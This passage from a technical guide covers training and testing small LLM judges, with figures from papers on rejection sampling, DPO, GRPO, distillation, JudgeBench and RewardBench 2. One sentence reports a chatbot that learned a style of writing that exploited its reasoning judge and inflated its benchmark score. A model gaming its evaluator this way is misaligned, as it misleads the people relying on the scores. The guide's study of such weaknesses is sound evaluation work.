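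Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used this method on Llama 3 70B. They constructed each pair so that the winner was known in advance, which meant they didn't need verdicts from people or a teacher. A model answered a user's question, then wrote a slightly different question and answered that, and the second answer was labelled the loser. For the bread question, the losing answer might have explained how to stop bread going mouldy.

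The researchers did this for 20,582 questions and sampled 15 judgments per pair. Another model, Mixtral 8x22B, generated the first round's judgments, and the judge in training generated the later ones. After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. Most of the gain came from safety questions and hard chat pairs, and accuracy on the hard chat pairs rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. In some of RewardBench's hard pairs, the losing response also answers a closely related question instead of the one asked, so the training data resembled part of the test. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.6% to 96.6%, and agreement with people on MT-Bench, excluding ties, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

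The filter checks the verdict but not the reasoning. If a judge is right about a pair only one time in ten, there is still a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) that at least one of 15 attempts will pass, and that lucky judgment becomes training text. A judge that always picks the first answer passes whenever the better answer comes first. An evaluator can require the judge to be right with the answers in both orders, or in most of its attempts, but this removes close pairs, as PandaLM's filter did.

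The method also needs a judge that is often right to begin with. Wang and colleagues did not test it on small models.

### Learning from bad judgments too

Rejection sampling throws the wrong judgments away. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses them, by training the judge on a good and a bad judgment of the same pair:

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(*g*)/π₀(*g*)) − ln(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))])

Here π(*g*) and π(*b*) are the probabilities that the judge gives to the good and the bad judgment, and π₀ gives the same probabilities before training. The number β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the good judgment's probability and halves the bad one's, the bracket equals ln 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

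The loss depends only on the gap between the two judgments' likelihoods, so it also falls if both become less likely, as long as the bad one drops further. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) therefore adds the ordinary supervised loss on the good judgment, which pushes its probability up.

That project trained Llama 3.1 8B on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, which included single-answer tasks as well as pairs. The labels came with the datasets, and the labels on pairs recorded people's preferences. For each example, another model wrote one explanation in favour of the correct label and one in favour of a wrong label. The researchers left the explanations out of 30% of the training examples. Training took 16 hours on eight H100 processors.

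The model that wrote the explanations already had the verdict it was supposed to defend, so its text may show how to argue for a verdict but not how to reach one. The explanation contradicted the verdict in 0.8% of the good judgments and 23.7% of the bad ones. The researchers removed the good judgments that had this contradiction.

The trained judge averaged 77.5% accuracy on six pairwise test collections, compared with 68.8% for the original Llama model. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.1% on RewardBench but fell from 73.0% to 68.8% on LFQA, a collection of long answers. Because these figures compare the trained judge with the original model, they do not isolate the effect of the bad judgments.

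### A reward for the right verdict

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to supply a good explanation. The judge writes its own, and a program gives it a reward:

*R* = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

A common way to use this reward is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge writes a group of judgments of the same pair, and each one gets an advantage:

advantage = (*R* − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

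Training makes every token in a judgment more likely if the judgment's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the judgments in a group are all right or all wrong, they get the same reward, and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

*J1* (2025), which trained Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters, added a stricter reward. The reward is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. For example, suppose a small judge makes four attempts at the bread pair, each with one judgment per order, and the answer about starch is labeled the winner.

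| Attempt | Starch answer first | Starch answer second | Reward for each verdict | Reward for both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 and 0 | 0 |

When each verdict gets its own reward, the two orders form separate groups. When the starch answer comes first, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. When the starch answer comes second, the right judgment gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

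With the stricter reward, both judgments in attempt 1 get +1.73 and all the others get −0.58, including the two correct judgments in attempts 2 and 3. The judge gets no credit for those two because it may have picked the starch answer based only on its position.

More generally, let *p*₁ be the judge's chance of being right when the better answer comes first and *p*₂ its chance when the better answer comes second. If the two judgments are independent, the average rewards are

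reward for each verdict: (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2

reward for both orders: *p*₁*p*₂

A judge that always picks the first answer earns 0.5 under the plain reward, the same as one that flips a coin. Under the stricter reward it earns 0, and the coin-flipper earns 0.25. The stricter reward also focuses training on the order that the judge gets wrong more often. In the table, *p*₁ is 0.75 and *p*₂ is 0.25, so raising *p*₂ by one point adds 0.75 points to the average reward, while raising *p*₁ by the same amount adds only 0.25. Under the plain reward, either increase adds half a point.

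However, a judge with an extreme position bias gets a reward of 0 on every attempt, so rewards don't differ within a group and it cannot learn. It should therefore first be trained with supervision on swapped copies until it is right in both orders at least some of the time.

Neither reward teaches the judge to be uncertain. Suppose two thirds of the teacher's votes favour A, and the program draws the label at random in that proportion. A judge that always picks A earns 0.67 on average, while one that picks A two thirds of the time earns only 0.56. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the judge towards the most frequent verdict and discards most of the information in a soft label.

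### Three stages in FairJudge

*FairJudge* combines supervised training, DPO and GRPO. Its labels came from a teacher, GPT-4, which had scored the JudgeLM data that the researchers used. They sampled about 7,900 of the 100,000 pairs, removing those where both answers were poor and raising the share of hard pairs from 6% to 17%.

The supervised stage taught the judge to apply written criteria and use a fixed format. For DPO, the good judgments came from a stronger model and the bad ones from the judge itself or a weaker model. In the GRPO stage, a correct pairwise verdict earned 2 points and a wrong one 0. Other rewards covered scores for single answers and short outputs that contained only the verdict. The researchers wanted pairwise verdicts to agree with single-answer scores, and their paper uses "consistency" to mean this agreement, not whether a verdict stays the same when the answers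 are swapped.

They also trained versions that skipped one stage. The table shows agreement with the labels, ties included, for the 8-billion-parameter judge:

| Test pairs | Before training | No supervised stage | No DPO | No GRPO | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (people's labels) | 69.6% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| JudgeLM (GPT-4's labels) | 73.8% | 76.3% | 77.6% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
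| *FairJudge*'s own | 66.4% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 68.9% | 71.5% |

Each stage improved results on all three collections by 1.1 to 3.4 points, but none was essential. The smallest gain on PandaLM's test is only about 11 pairs out of 999. On the same test, the full judge did slightly better than JudgeLM's 33-billion-parameter model (75.2%), although it is a quarter of the size and its labels came from the same teacher. The full judge also started from a much newer model, which had reached 69.6% without any training as a judge.

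### Correcting the small judge's own text

A reward for the verdict does not show where the reasoning went wrong, because every token in a judgment gets the same advantage. On-policy distillation gives feedback on each token. The small judge writes a judgment, and the teacher then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token after the same preceding text. The training signal for a token is

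ln *q* − ln *p*

where *q* is the teacher's probability for the token and *p* the small judge's. Suppose the judge writes that bread goes stale in the fridge because it loses moisture. If the judge gave "moisture" a probability of 0.5 at that point and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.30 and training makes the word less likely. If the judge instead writes "starch" at a point where it gave the word 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the signal is +1.39.

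Following these signals reduces a version of the KL divergence:

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), summed over every possible next token

The sum weights each token by the small judge's own probability, so it penalizes the judge most for writing things the teacher would not. The judge does not have to reproduce every phrase the teacher might have used, which it is too small to do.

The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write, and in its usual form both models must use the same tokenizer. Evaluators whose teacher is a hosted model often cannot use it.

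#### RM-OPD

Su and colleagues used on-policy distillation to combine three specialists into one judge. They first used GRPO to train one specialist each for mathematics, code and safety, on 74,000 pairs in all. Nearly all the mathematics labels came from checkable answers, while the code and safety labels came from existing preference datasets. A new judge, which never trained on the labels, then wrote eight judgments per pair, and the specialist for that subject corrected them.

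For comparison, the researchers trained another judge directly on all three subjects with the verdict reward. The table shows average accuracy over 16 sets of test pairs:

| Starting model | Before training | Verdict reward, all subjects | On-policy distillation | The three specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.1% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 75.1% |

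Distillation beat the verdict reward by 3 to 4 points with the same starting models and pairs, but it also required training three specialists. Each specialist had 7 billion parameters, as many as the final judge, so the test shows that the method can merge skills but not whether it can compress a large teacher.

Judgments in mathematics were so long that they made up 63% of the text. When the researchers stopped correcting for this imbalance, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. Anyone training a judge on a mix of subjects should check for the same problem.

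The specialists also saw written criteria that the judge in training did not. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but the average judgment grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, far longer than most chat answers. Skill at checking mathematics and code carried over very little to ordinary chat pairs, which were not part of the training. On these pairs, the DeepSeek-based judge rose from 59.4% to 61.0%, while the judge trained with the verdict reward fell to 58.1%.

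#### Using the reasons people give

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a judge without a larger teacher. People chose the answer they preferred in each pair and wrote a sentence or two explaining why. The same model acts as both student and teacher. As the student, it sees only the pair and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it also sees the human-written reason, and its probabilities are used to correct the student's text. After training, the judge can compare answers without a human-written reason.

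The reason changes the teacher's probabilities most where the judgment names a criterion. These words made up 0.4% of the text but 11.1% of the total divergence between student and teacher. To sort the changes, the researchers compared entropies:

Δ*H* = entropy of the student's next-token probabilities − entropy of the teacher's

When Δ*H* is positive, the reason has made the model more certain. In one example, a person had written that an answer "correctly includes" something, and the teacher put 97% of its probability on "Correctness" as the next criterion. When Δ*H* is negative, the reason has made the model less certain. For a story, the student gave "Originality" 83%, but the person had stressed verifiable facts in their reason, and the teacher spread its probability over words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

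Hong and colleagues suspected that the first kind of correction teaches the judge to memorise the wording of a criterion and the second kind teaches its meaning. They therefore ignored the 70% of tokens with the highest Δ*H* and trained on the rest. The overall column averages accuracy on two test collections, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2:

| Judge and training | Overall | Chat (RM-Bench) | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) |
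|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, verdict reward | 76.1% | 68.9% | 86.3% |
| 4B, corrections on all tokens | 77.7% | 75.7% | 85.8% |
| 4B, corrections on selected tokens | 79.0% | 78.0% | 84.2% |
| 30B, verdict reward | 80.3% | 74.1% | 87.4% |
| 30B, corrections on all tokens | 80.2% | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| 30B, corrections on selected tokens | 82.5% | 80.5% | 84.2% |

The corrections helped most on chat, where a judge has to decide what matters before it can compare the answers. The verdict reward did better on mathematics, where everyone agrees that the answer should be correct. However, the judges trained with the verdict reward were not given the human reasons, so part of the gain from the corrections may come from the extra information rather than the method.

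The choice of tokens mattered. At 30B, training on a random 30% of tokens gave 79.6% overall, and training on the 30% with the highest Δ*H* gave 79.2%. The judge trained on selected tokens also used a wider range of criteria than the judge trained on all tokens. Both results fit the researchers' explanation about wording and meaning, though neither is a direct test of it.

An evaluator who has saved a teacher's explanations could try them in place of human reasons. The researchers left out ties, so a judge that has to call ties would need a separate test. More than half of the distinct validation pairs in HelpSteer3, their source, were exact copies of training pairs, so they had to remove them.

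### Accuracy and computation at small sizes

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured what reasoning adds and what it costs in small models. They took Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a stretch of reasoning first, and had them judge RewardBench's pairs in both orders. They did not train the models as judges. Each cell shows accuracy without and then with reasoning, and the last column shows how much more computation reasoning took, depending on the category:

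| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0% / 83.0% | 44.5% / 46.6% | 47.8% / 48.1% | 51.5% / 70.3% | 1.4 to 4.3 times |
| 1.7B | 86.5% / 93.0% | 46.6% / 60.1% | 71.6% / 71.7% | 65.8% / 86.9% | 1.3 to 2.9 times |
| 4B | 95.1% / 96.1% | 60.1% / 78.8% | 84.2% / 87.7% | 77.1% / 96.1% | 1.5 to 2.5 times |

Reasoning added about 10 points to the average over the four categories at every model size. But even with reasoning, the 0.6B model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than chance, so reasoning did not make up for its small size.

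The 1.7B model averaged 77.9% with reasoning, close to the 4B model's 79.1% without it. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters, so the larger model needs about 2.4 times as much per token, but the smaller model has to process extra tokens for its reasoning, and the two options use about the same amount in total. The larger model will usually answer sooner, because a model can read its whole input at once but has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

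For the same reason, the ratios in the table understate how much longer a judge takes when it reasons. *FairJudge*'s 8B judge took 16 minutes and 52 seconds to judge 1,000 examples with written reasoning, about 13 times as long as the 1 minute and 19 seconds it took with the verdict alone. The Qwen3 judges also wrote some text with reasoning switched off, and on chat pairs writing it took about 16% of the 4B model's computation. A classifier writes no text, so using one would save more than the table suggests.

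Reasoning was a better use of computation than voting. A majority vote of three calls without reasoning tripled the 4B model's computation and raised its average by less than 1 point. Adding a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the average by about 6 points using 1.2 to 1.6 times the computation, not counting the computation needed to write the reference. On safety, a list of criteria worked better than reasoning and brought the 4B model to 95.3%.

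Reasoning also made the 4B model less sensitive to the order of the two answers. Its average swap consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. Almost all of the gain came on the harder material, and consistency on ordinary chat was 95.3% with or without reasoning. When the researchers padded the worse answer, reasoning raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%.

A reasoning judge can still be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a chatbot trained to be preferred by a pairwise reasoning judge learned a way of writing that exploited judges and did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that relies on LLM judges.

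### When a plain classifier is the better choice

Reasoning helps little on ordinary chat. In Jayarao and colleagues' comparison, it corrected the verdict on 2.7% of ordinary chat pairs and introduced an error on 1.8%. On hard chat pairs, it corrected 22.5% and introduced an error on 4.0%. RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs are easy, so there may be more room for improvement when the answers are closely matched, but *Self-Taught Evaluators* also reports only small gains on MT-Bench.

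Training on more labels improved JudgeLM at every model size. It can be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than reasoning, because the evaluator pays for the labels once but pays for reasoning on every pair the judge evaluates.

The only direct comparison between judges that write out their reasoning and judges that don't is at a much larger size. Both models started from Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings. The model that returned only scores reached 88.8% on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues' reasoning judge reached 85.6% after one round of rejection sampling and 87.0% after further rounds. The scoring model was better on hard chat, safety and reasoning tasks but worse on ordinary chat (91.3% against 96.9%). Different teams trained the two models, and the scoring model judged one answer at a time, so the result shows mainly that a judge can do well without writing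 anything.

A classifier is also the natural choice for soft labels. When a judge reasons first, its reasoning has usually determined the winner before the verdict, so the verdict probabilities are a poor measure of how close the pair was. Estimating that closeness takes repeated calls, each with its own reasoning.

If only some pairs are hard, the evaluator can use a classifier for the easy ones and a reasoning judge for the rest. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) points out that reasoning is wasted when a judge would give the same verdict without it, and that choosing when to reason helps less as models grow. The classifier can judge every pair in both orders and send the reasoning judge those where the two verdicts conflict or no outcome has a clear lead. At the speeds of *FairJudge*'s 8B judge, this would take under five minutes for 1,000 examples if 20% were sent on, compared with 17 minutes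 for reasoning about all of them. The reasoning judge would never see the pairs that the classifier gets wrong with confidence, so those errors would remain.

A classifier is therefore a poor first filter for mathematics, code and detailed instructions, where a fluent wrong answer can look better than a plain correct one. For those tasks, the evaluator should use a judge that reasons first or supply a reference answer. For everyday chat questions judged in large numbers, a classifier trained on good labels is the better starting point, and reasoning is worth the extra compute only if it improves accuracy on human-labelled pairs from the same source.

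## Checking the small judge against its teacher and against people

An evaluator needs to know how well a finished small judge reproduces the teacher's labels, how often it matches people's preferences, and how often it is right when one answer is demonstrably correct. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, because it may copy the teacher's mistakes and because people sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer, as a reader who knows nothing about starch might in the bread example.

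Measuring agreement with the teacher, agreement with people, and correctness requires different labels. The teacher's labels are cheap enough to collect by the thousand, while human labels are expensive. Correctness labels are available only for questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. Papers sometimes conflate these measures. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, for example, uses "accuracy" to mean the trained pairwise judges' agreement with a larger model's labels.

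### Why agreement with the teacher is not accuracy

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, each with one better answer, and no judge may call a tie. The teacher is right on 850 pairs, and the small judge gives the same label as the teacher on 900. On the other 100, one of them is right and the other is wrong, so the small judge's accuracy depends on where those 100 pairs fall:

| Disagreements where the teacher is right | Disagreements where the teacher is wrong | Small judge's accuracy |
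|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 75% |
| 85 | 15 | 78% |
| 50 | 50 | 85% |
| 0 | 100 | 95% |

If the teacher's accuracy is *t*, the agreement is *a*, and *x* is the share of all pairs on which the two disagree and the teacher is wrong, then

small judge's accuracy = *t* + *a* − 1 + 2*x*

The second row assumes that the small judge is equally likely to depart from the teacher whether the teacher is right or wrong. A small judge can do better than this if training has smoothed out some of the teacher's random errors. The evaluator cannot tell which row applies from agreement with the teacher alone.

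People can find out which judge is more accurate by labelling only the pairs on which the two disagree. If the judges disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and people side with the small judge on 40 and with the teacher on 60, the small judge is 2 percentage points less accurate on this sample. With 100 labels, the true gap could be from about 0 to 4 points.

To compare Jev with GPT-6, Li and colleagues had a team member judge the items on which the two disagreed, without seeing the benchmark's labels or the judges' verdicts. On JudgeBench, this person sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 disagreements and with Jev on one, and could not decide the other 11. Bad labels therefore do not explain Jev's lower score on that benchmark.

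Comparing the two judges does not reveal errors they share, so people also have to label a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree. This sample can also expose faults in the benchmark. When Li and colleagues checked a benchmark of factual answers, both judges had disagreed with its label on 26 items, and the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them.

Zhu and colleagues compare JudgeLM's 90% agreement with GPT-4 to the 82% agreement among people. Another reason to distrust this comparison is that a judge can agree with GPT-4 often without matching human labels as often. On PandaLM's test pairs, GPT-4 matched about 66% of the human labels, so a judge that agreed with GPT-4 on 90% of pairs could match anywhere from about 56% to 76% of them. JudgeLM's largest model did match 75%, but establishing that required comparing its verdicts with the human labels.

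Language models also tend to agree with each other more than with people. When Zheng and colleagues compared judges on Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other 96% of the time but with people only 83% and 84% of the time, respectively. By JudgeLM's standard, either of these 2023 models would have surpassed human agreement.

### A test protocol

The following test answers all three questions:

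1. Draw about 400 pairs from the held-out questions and chatbots, one pair per question, in the mix of subjects the judge will see in use.
2. Have at least three people label each pair independently, without seeing the chatbots' names or any judge's verdict. Vary the order of the answers between people and save every vote.
3. Run the small judge on every pair in both orders, with the prompt and the rule for conflicts that it will have in use.
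4. Put the same pairs through the teacher's full labelling procedure twice.
5. Calculate the small judge's agreement with the teacher, with single people and with the majority of people. Give each figure with and without ties, and state how many pairs it covers. Add Cohen's kappa and the swap consistency.
6. Break the results down by subject and by how close the answers are.
7. Repeat the test on a separate set of pairs in which one answer is provably correct.

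People should label before they see the judge's verdict because it can sway them. When a person in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. The participants found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake in their own vote and others may have deferred to GPT-4, but researchers can't tell which from a label collected after the person has seen the verdict.

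The teacher labels the test pairs twice to measure how often it agrees with itself, which is a practical ceiling on how often the small judge can agree with it. If the two sets of labels match on 92% of pairs, a small judge that matches either set on 90% has little left to learn from this teacher.

The evaluator should also work out a simple baseline every time, which is the score a judge would get by always naming the same position or the same chatbot. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a small open model that judges by comparing numerical representations of texts. The model scored 58.1% on one benchmark, which looks better than guessing, but it had given the same answer to every item.

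#### Confidence intervals

A score from a sample of *n* independent pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the measured share. For 80% on 400 pairs this is ±3.9 points. If the 400 pairs cover eight subjects equally, each subject has 50, and its interval is ±11 points. A subject that matters needs a few hundred pairs of its own. With many subjects, a few will also look unusually good or bad by chance, so a surprising result deserves a second sample.

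The formula gives too narrow an interval when several pairs share a question, because a judge that misinterprets the question may get all of them wrong. A bootstrap avoids this problem. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's pairs together, until the new sample is as large as the original. The evaluator then recalculates the score and repeats the process about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Li and colleagues use this method, as does Subramanian.

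It is better to compare two judges on the pairs where only one of them is right. If the teacher matches people on 84% of 400 pairs and the small judge on 80%, with the teacher alone right on 28 pairs and the small judge alone on 12, the interval for the difference is 4 ± 3.1 points. This excludes zero, even though the judges' separate intervals overlap. The other 360 pairs have the same result for both judges, so they add no noise to the comparison.

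#### Close and distant pairs

The closeness of a pair can be measured by how the human votes split (3–0 for clear pairs, 2–1 for close ones) or by the gap in win rate between the two chatbots. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from about 70% for the most evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for the least evenly matched. Average agreement therefore depends heavily on which chatbots are tested.

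Li and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by counting how many of 13 other judges got it wrong. On items that all 13 got right, Jev scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. Jev trailed GPT-6 by 13 points on items that three to five judges got wrong, and by 15 points on items that six to nine got wrong. On the hardest items, which at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, though many of those labels were questionable. A test with only easy pairs would have shown almost no difference between the cheap judge and the expensive one.

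### What the MT-Bench study measured

Zheng and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with 58 people is the source of the common statement that LLM judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other. These are the results for the first turn of the conversations, with the number of votes in brackets:

| Comparison | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
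| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| GPT-4 and the majority of people | 67% (821) | 85% (546) |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% (892) | 90% (631) |

Random labels would agree 33% of the time with ties included and 50% with ties excluded. GPT-4's four-point lead over people in the right-hand column is about the size of its margin of error. On the second turn, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less often than they agreed with each other (66% against 67%). It is fair to call the two agreement rates about the same, but the comparison covers GPT-4 and the chatbots of 2023, some of which were easy to tell apart.

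#### What leaving out ties does

The right-hand column excludes declared ties and every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, since those pairs also counted as ties. This removes over a third of the GPT-4 comparisons, and most of those removed are probably close pairs.

The effect is larger with weaker judges. On about 3,060 Arena votes, three judges had these results:

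| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left | Votes where judge and person chose the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 | about 1,690 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 | about 1,300 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 | about 1,240 |

With ties excluded, Claude is only 3 points behind GPT-4 in agreement with people. But GPT-4 picked the same winner as the person on about 450 more pairs, because Claude's verdicts more often ended in a tie or a conflict.

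#### One person or the majority

A judge's score can change a great deal depending on whether it is compared with one person or with the majority of several people. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time and with the majority of a large group 100% of the time. The 12-point gap between 80% and 68% doesn't show that the judge is better than people at judging, because it arises from the noise that personal taste adds to each person's choices but not to the judge's.

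So 81% is the wrong upper limit for GPT-4's 85% agreement. A judge matches single votes most often by picking the most common vote on every pair, which is why Zheng and colleagues use the agreement between one person and the majority as the upper limit. GPT-4 was 5 points below that limit when ties were excluded and 15 points below it when they were included. The limit is somewhat too high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

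If GPT-4 had been close to the consensus, it should have agreed with the majority more often than with single votes. The two rates were nearly the same, but there were only about 1.6 votes per pair, so the "majority" was often one person. This is the reason to collect at least three votes per pair. The evaluator can then report the small judge's agreement with both single votes and the majority. To see how a person does in the same position, the evaluator can leave out one person at a time and measure how often that person matches the majority of the rest.

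### JudgeBench

Human votes are unreliable when voters cannot check the answers. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built a test in which the correct answer wins. They took difficult questions with known solutions, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept those it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

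The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they are similar in style. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so a judge cannot do well by preferring longer answers or a familiar chatbot. The researchers also had a second model check each answer, and removed those that an automatic marker had failed only for their formatting. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

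Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders. It scores a point if it picks the correct answer twice, or once with a tie in the other order. Conflicting verdicts and two ties count as wrong.

| Judge | Score | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.1% | 29.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
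| Skywork critic, 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |

All six models were trained as judges. GPT-4o, without such training, scored 56.6% when prompted to solve the problem first.

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a guessing rate of 50%, which is right for a judge that guesses once per pair and sticks to its choice. A judge that tosses a coin on each call would score only 25%, as it would under *J1*'s stricter reward. JudgeLM-7B's 25.1% matches that rate, while PandaLM scored lower because 479 of its 700 verdicts were ties. Both models could read only 2,048 tokens, so the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. The scores show that these judges were useless on this material, but not how well the judges would have done with complete answers.

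The scoring rule also affects the comparison with reward models, which never give conflicting verdicts. Tan and colleagues found that reward models generally did better than LLM judges. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while the critic built on the same model scored 53.4%. The critic gave conflicting verdicts on 18.9% of pairs, and because it never called a tie, one verdict in each conflict was correct. Averaged over single calls, its accuracy is therefore 53.4 + 18.9/2 = 62.9%, about the same as the reward model's.

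After training, the 8B critic scored 12.6 points more than its untrained starting model with GPT-4o's prompt, and the 70B critic scored 5.1 points more. But gains on pairs like those in the training set can overstate how much a judge has improved. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, training raised accuracy from 62.3% to 76.4% on held-out pairs of this kind, but by only 6 points, from 47.5%, on JudgeBench.

Scores have since risen sharply. In November 2026, Subramanian measured 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 when both could reason before deciding. Fourteen cheaper models that return probabilities without writing any text scored between 66.6% and 84.6%, and eleven of them reached 90% to 93% when also given a reference answer from GPT-5.6. These figures average the probabilities over both orders, so a model can be marked correct even when its two verdicts conflict, and they are not comparable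 with the 2024 figures. Kev-4B, for example, scored 66.6% but changed its verdict with the order on 38.6% of pairs, so it could not have scored more than 61.4% under the original rule.

The fourteen cheaper models scored almost the same on MT-Bench, each agreeing with between 80% and 86% of the human votes when ties were excluded. A good score on those votes is weak evidence that one of today's small judges can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one.

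An evaluator can use JudgeBench's method to build a private test from any questions with known solutions. The model under test should not write the answers, because models have trouble detecting their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% on a set built from its own answers. The set also has to be large enough to give stable scores. When Tan and colleagues expanded the knowledge questions from 154 pairs to 770, the ranking of six judges stayed the same, but some scores moved by more than 4 points.

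### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, cover a wider range of material. Their test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six domains, the judge has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains errors of fact |
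| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | It helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | It is incorrect, while several other answers are equally correct |

The last domain uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This tests whether the judge gives very different scores to equally good answers, which accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't measure. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

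Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 for reward models but also ran LLM judges on it. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, had the highest score in 2025 at 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). It was strongest on focus (98.4%) and safety (96.7%) and weakest on following precise instructions (66.3%), and Gemini beat it by 12 points in mathematics. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

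In Subramanian's tests, on 300 prompts without the ties domain, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88.5% and GPT-5.6 87.8%, both with reasoning. The fourteen cheaper models ranged from 57.3% to 87.0%. If each prompt counts equally and the ties domain is left out, Skywork-Reward-V2's published results come to about 89%, because the domains in which it did best have the most prompts. Opus's score therefore shouldn't be read as a four-point advance on the 84.1% of 2025. On a sample of 100 prompts, Li and colleagues reported scores of 79% for a slightly different Skywork model, 75% for GPT-6 and 73% for Jev, though the sample was too small to rank them. Small trained models have been competitive on this test, unlike on JudgeBench.

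A pairwise judge cannot take the best-of-four test directly, because it sees only two answers at a time. The evaluator can instead split each prompt into three pairs, each matching the good answer with one of the bad ones, and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. The pairwise accuracy will be higher than a best-of-four score, because a judge that has an independent 90% chance of judging each pair correctly gets all three right only 73% of the time.

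Malik and colleagues also tested whether the RewardBench 2 score predicts how well a reward model works in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to the questions in several other benchmarks, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the score. The score poorly predicted which reward model would train the best chatbot. Models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced chatbots of similar quality, and some high scorers did badly when they came from a different model family than the chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results in training. Ranking chatbots is a different task from both picking answers and training a chatbot, so a judge that will rank chatbots has to be checked on that task.

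### Judging single pairs and ranking chatbots

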